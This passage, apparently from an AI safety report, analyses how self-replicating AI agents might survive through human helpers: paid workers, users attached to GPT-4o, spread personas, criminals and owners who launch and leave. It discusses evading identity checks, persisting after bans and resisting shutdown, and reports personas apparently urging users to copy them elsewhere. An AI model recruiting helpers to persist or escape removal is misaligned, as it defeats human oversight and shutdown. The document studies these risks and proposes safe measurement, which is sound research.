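Participants were giving a small bonus to a well-known charity, at no risk to themselves. Lending a payment card to an unknown agent is a much larger favour. Even if people gave an agent as much as they gave Save the Children, it would need about 85 conversations a day to rent one GPU at $1 an hour, taking a pound as $1.33. The agent could easily hold that many conversations, but it would have to find 85 people a day willing to chat for ten minutes, which the study paid its participants to do.

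The AI's advantage also seems to depend on speed. In a separate experiment on political opinions, the AI normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to a human writer's length and pace, it was no more persuasive than champion debaters who had received extra coaching. An agent pretending to be human would have to write within similar limits. An agent running on hardware like Anthropic's 15 TV boxes would be slow anyway, because they would need about a quarter of an hour to write 294 words.

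About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This matters a great deal if an agent needs somebody to keep paying its bills, but little if it needs one favour, such as help opening an account.

### Users attached to a model or persona

Some people have tried to keep an AI model available without being paid to. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from Keep4o, the campaign to keep the model.

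Attachment was only one motive. In a smaller sample of 1,482 posts, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%). Other users had built their work around the model and complained that they had lost a tool. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make the attachment a safety concern.

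The Keep4o campaign kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, but OpenAI still controlled the decision because users did not have the weights. Admirers of an open-weight model could keep it running without anyone's permission. Still, the campaigners asked a company to continue a product, which is weak evidence that they would hide a running agent from the police.

Other users have spread particular AI personas. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" an AI, usually GPT-4o. Many shared prompts they called "seeds", meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked. Users also made "spores", collections of text that describe one persona in enough detail to continue it elsewhere. They often moved personas to other companies' models, and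 in many cases the AI seems to have suggested this.

When moderators removed the posts, users often set up their own forums. One user joked that people were "being used as copy and paste bots". According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of the cases developed into a project, such as spreading these texts or campaigning for AI rights.

Lopez chose the accounts by hand, so they do not show how common this behaviour is. It is also debatable whether the personas cause it or people share texts they like. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the comparison with parasites had mostly been used as a description, and considers what it would predict. People copied personas from one service to another for free, which is the important observation for survival. But these personas ran in ordinary chat windows and did nothing until their users typed, so they were very different from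 agents that keep themselves running.

### Personality self-replicators

An agent could copy its own persona in much the same way. The early 2026 forum post on personality self-replicators discusses provider-dependent agents such as OpenClaw. It gives the total size of the few text files that define one as about 50 kilobytes. Copying these files doesn't require moving any weights, so the copy can keep using a commercial model far too large for the agent to steal or run.

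The paper also argues that agents could evolve over time to persist better than anyone intended, at least within the limits of the underlying model. Agents edit their own files, so copies will come to differ, and those best at spreading will become more common. An agent might also redesign its copies deliberately.

The post is about agents that copy themselves by technical means and leaves out personas that depend on users to spread them. But the two routes could easily combine. A spore serves much the same purpose as an agent's files, and a person who sets up the spore with another service does work the agent would otherwise have to do. The person can also pass an identity check that would stop the agent.

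In the discussion below the post, a reader who had used an OpenClaw agent for research objected that only the best commercial models made it effective, and that these were expensive. The reader also found the agent passive, because it kept asking for permission, but expected both obstacles to weaken within six to nine months, once open models matched Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that open models trail by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests they would match Opus 4.6 between June and September 2026, so the objection is probably weaker now.

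Another reader had hardly ever seen an agent pass the tests that websites use to block bots, so early replicators would fail often and in public, giving defenders time to study them. Those that succeeded might all depend on the same route, which defenders could then close. A third reader pointed out that cryptocurrency payments leave a trace, and that a large population of agents would leave a larger trace.

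The author replied that model providers process tens of trillions of tokens a day, so an agent's requests would be hard to recognise. But the author agreed that providers would be a powerful point of control as long as open models were bad at long tasks, and put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%. I think human help weakens the second objection most, because one person can get an agent past a test it always fails.

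One reader was more optimistic and expected most self-replicating agents to do useful work, since honest trade is a much larger part of the economy than fraud. That may be a reason to worry less about harm, but it would make the agents more likely to survive, because customers who depend on an agent have a reason to keep it running.

### Supporters, criminals and owners who leave

There is less evidence about people who would help an agent on principle. Lopez found users campaigning for AI rights, but mostly by publishing their demands openly. In the discussion of personality self-replicators, one person thought many people would be fascinated to share the Earth with another intelligent species. Another wanted early defences to be weak so that the public would become suitably alarmed. Both comments are opinions on a forum. There appears to be no documented case of a supporter sheltering an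 agent that others were trying to remove.

Criminals have a more obvious motive to help an agent. The abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar could attribute most clearly came from people who used software to hire other people, but in those cases the AI or program helped the criminal, not the other way round. Criminals keep botnets running for years when it pays, and they would presumably do the same for a profitable agent. But they would then be its operators and would want to control it.

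An owner who starts an agent and walks away is different, because the agent continues without support. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach". They expect some developers to do it for profit and others as an experiment or out of ideology. They compare the experimenters to the people who released Bitcoin. Their examples include Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. They describe both as only partly independent. The post on personality self-replicators mentions a developer who still wanted to release self-replicating agents after Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, argued against it.

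| Helper | What people have observed | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers | Software posting tasks, of which few were filled, and Luna hiring decorators | Workers keeping an unsupported agent running |
| Attached users | Users copying personas between services and campaigning for GPT-4o | Users hiding a running agent |
| Ideological supporters | Public campaigning and plans to release agents | Supporters sheltering agents from removal |
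| Criminals | People rebuilding botnets and paying others to open accounts | Criminals supporting an agent they do not control |
| Owners who leave | Partly independent agents with their own wallets | An agent that lasts for months after its owner leaves |

### What one helper could supply

A single committed person could meet all four requirements of survival for one copy of an agent.

The simplest way for a person to help an agent is to let it run on a computer at home. An agent that relies on a provider to run its model needs only an old laptop. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, would take up about 14 GB if compressed to half a byte per parameter. A good gaming computer can hold that, although compression might make the model less capable. No hosting company would be involved, and nobody would be searching the machine for an intruder.

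A helper could also supply a payment method or an account that has already passed an identity check. This may be the most valuable help for the least effort, since the agent might use the account for months after one favour. Copying also becomes easier, because the agent doesn't have to break into a computer if a person installs its files there. Finally, the helper could restart the machine after a power cut or move the agent to another company after a ban.

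But an agent that relies on one person stops when that person loses interest. To last longer, it has to find new helpers faster than it loses them, which is the same growth condition as in the birth-death model. Suppose each helper hosts one copy for 90 days on average, and each copy recruits a new helper every 60 days on average. A population that starts with one helper would then have a 67% chance of eventually dying out, and one that starts with five would have a 13% chance. The 90 and 60 days are assumptions, but the example shows that an agent could recruit slowly if its helpers stayed for a long time, whereas copies on hijacked machines may have only days to replace themselves.

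### Why helpers are also a risk

Helpers cost money unless they volunteer. The agent in the earlier example, which has $6 a day left after rent, would have to save for more than four days to pay one worker $25. Some workers would take the money and do nothing.

Any helper could report the agent. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, an agent with 20 helpers would have only a 36% chance of not being reported. A report might expose just one account, but a helper who knew about a shared wallet or the other machines could expose the whole population. People also sometimes resist pressure, as the student and the maintainer did with AISI's agent. Police could pose as workers or supporters, and payments to real helpers would leave a trail.

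Websites can also make recruitment harder. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple filtering rules on the 303 listings, and the rules flagged 52 with one false alarm. A more careful employer could evade the rules by wording its listings differently, so such filters would mainly stop crude attempts.

A helper could also take control of the agent. Anyone with access to the machine it runs on can read its notes, change its instructions or empty its wallet. An agent that earned money would be worth stealing, and it could do little to stop someone who controls its power supply.

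An agent is still largely under human control if its sponsor can switch it off. The authorities can arrest the sponsor or order a shutdown, as they would with a botnet. Qu and colleagues suggest that people who knowingly enable such agents should remain liable for the harm the agents do, which would also deter some helpers. But it makes little difference to the victims whether an agent acts for itself or for a criminal.

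The objection is much weaker when many people each do a small job, because they may not know what the agent is or be able to stop it. It also doesn't apply to an owner who has deleted the passwords and left. Tests of agents working alone therefore probably understate the agents' chances most at steps where one favour is enough, such as an identity check. They are less misleading about the months of maintenance that follow, when an agent would need loyal helpers or a steady supply of new ones.

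### Measuring recruitment safely

Researchers could run an ethical experiment without a real self-replicating agent. They could enroll adults who agree in advance to a study that may conceal some details until the end, and ask them to keep a harmless program running on a spare computer. As in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, they could assign participants at random to an AI or a human recruiter. Some participants assigned to the AI would know what it was, and the others would find out afterwards.

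The most useful results would be the share of people who agree, the cost per helper and how long each one keeps the program running. The researchers could then send a notice asking participants to remove the program, and record how many comply, ignore the notice or report the recruiter. They could also count how many people change the program for their own benefit. These results would give rough estimates of how quickly an agent gains and loses helpers, which nobody has measured.

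Participants would know that a research institution backed the study, so they would probably be more willing to help than people facing a real legal risk. The experiment would also miss criminals and committed supporters, who are unlikely to sign up but might be the most persistent helpers. Researchers could learn a little about supporters by interviewing people who already spread personas, as long as they did not encourage anyone to do more of it.
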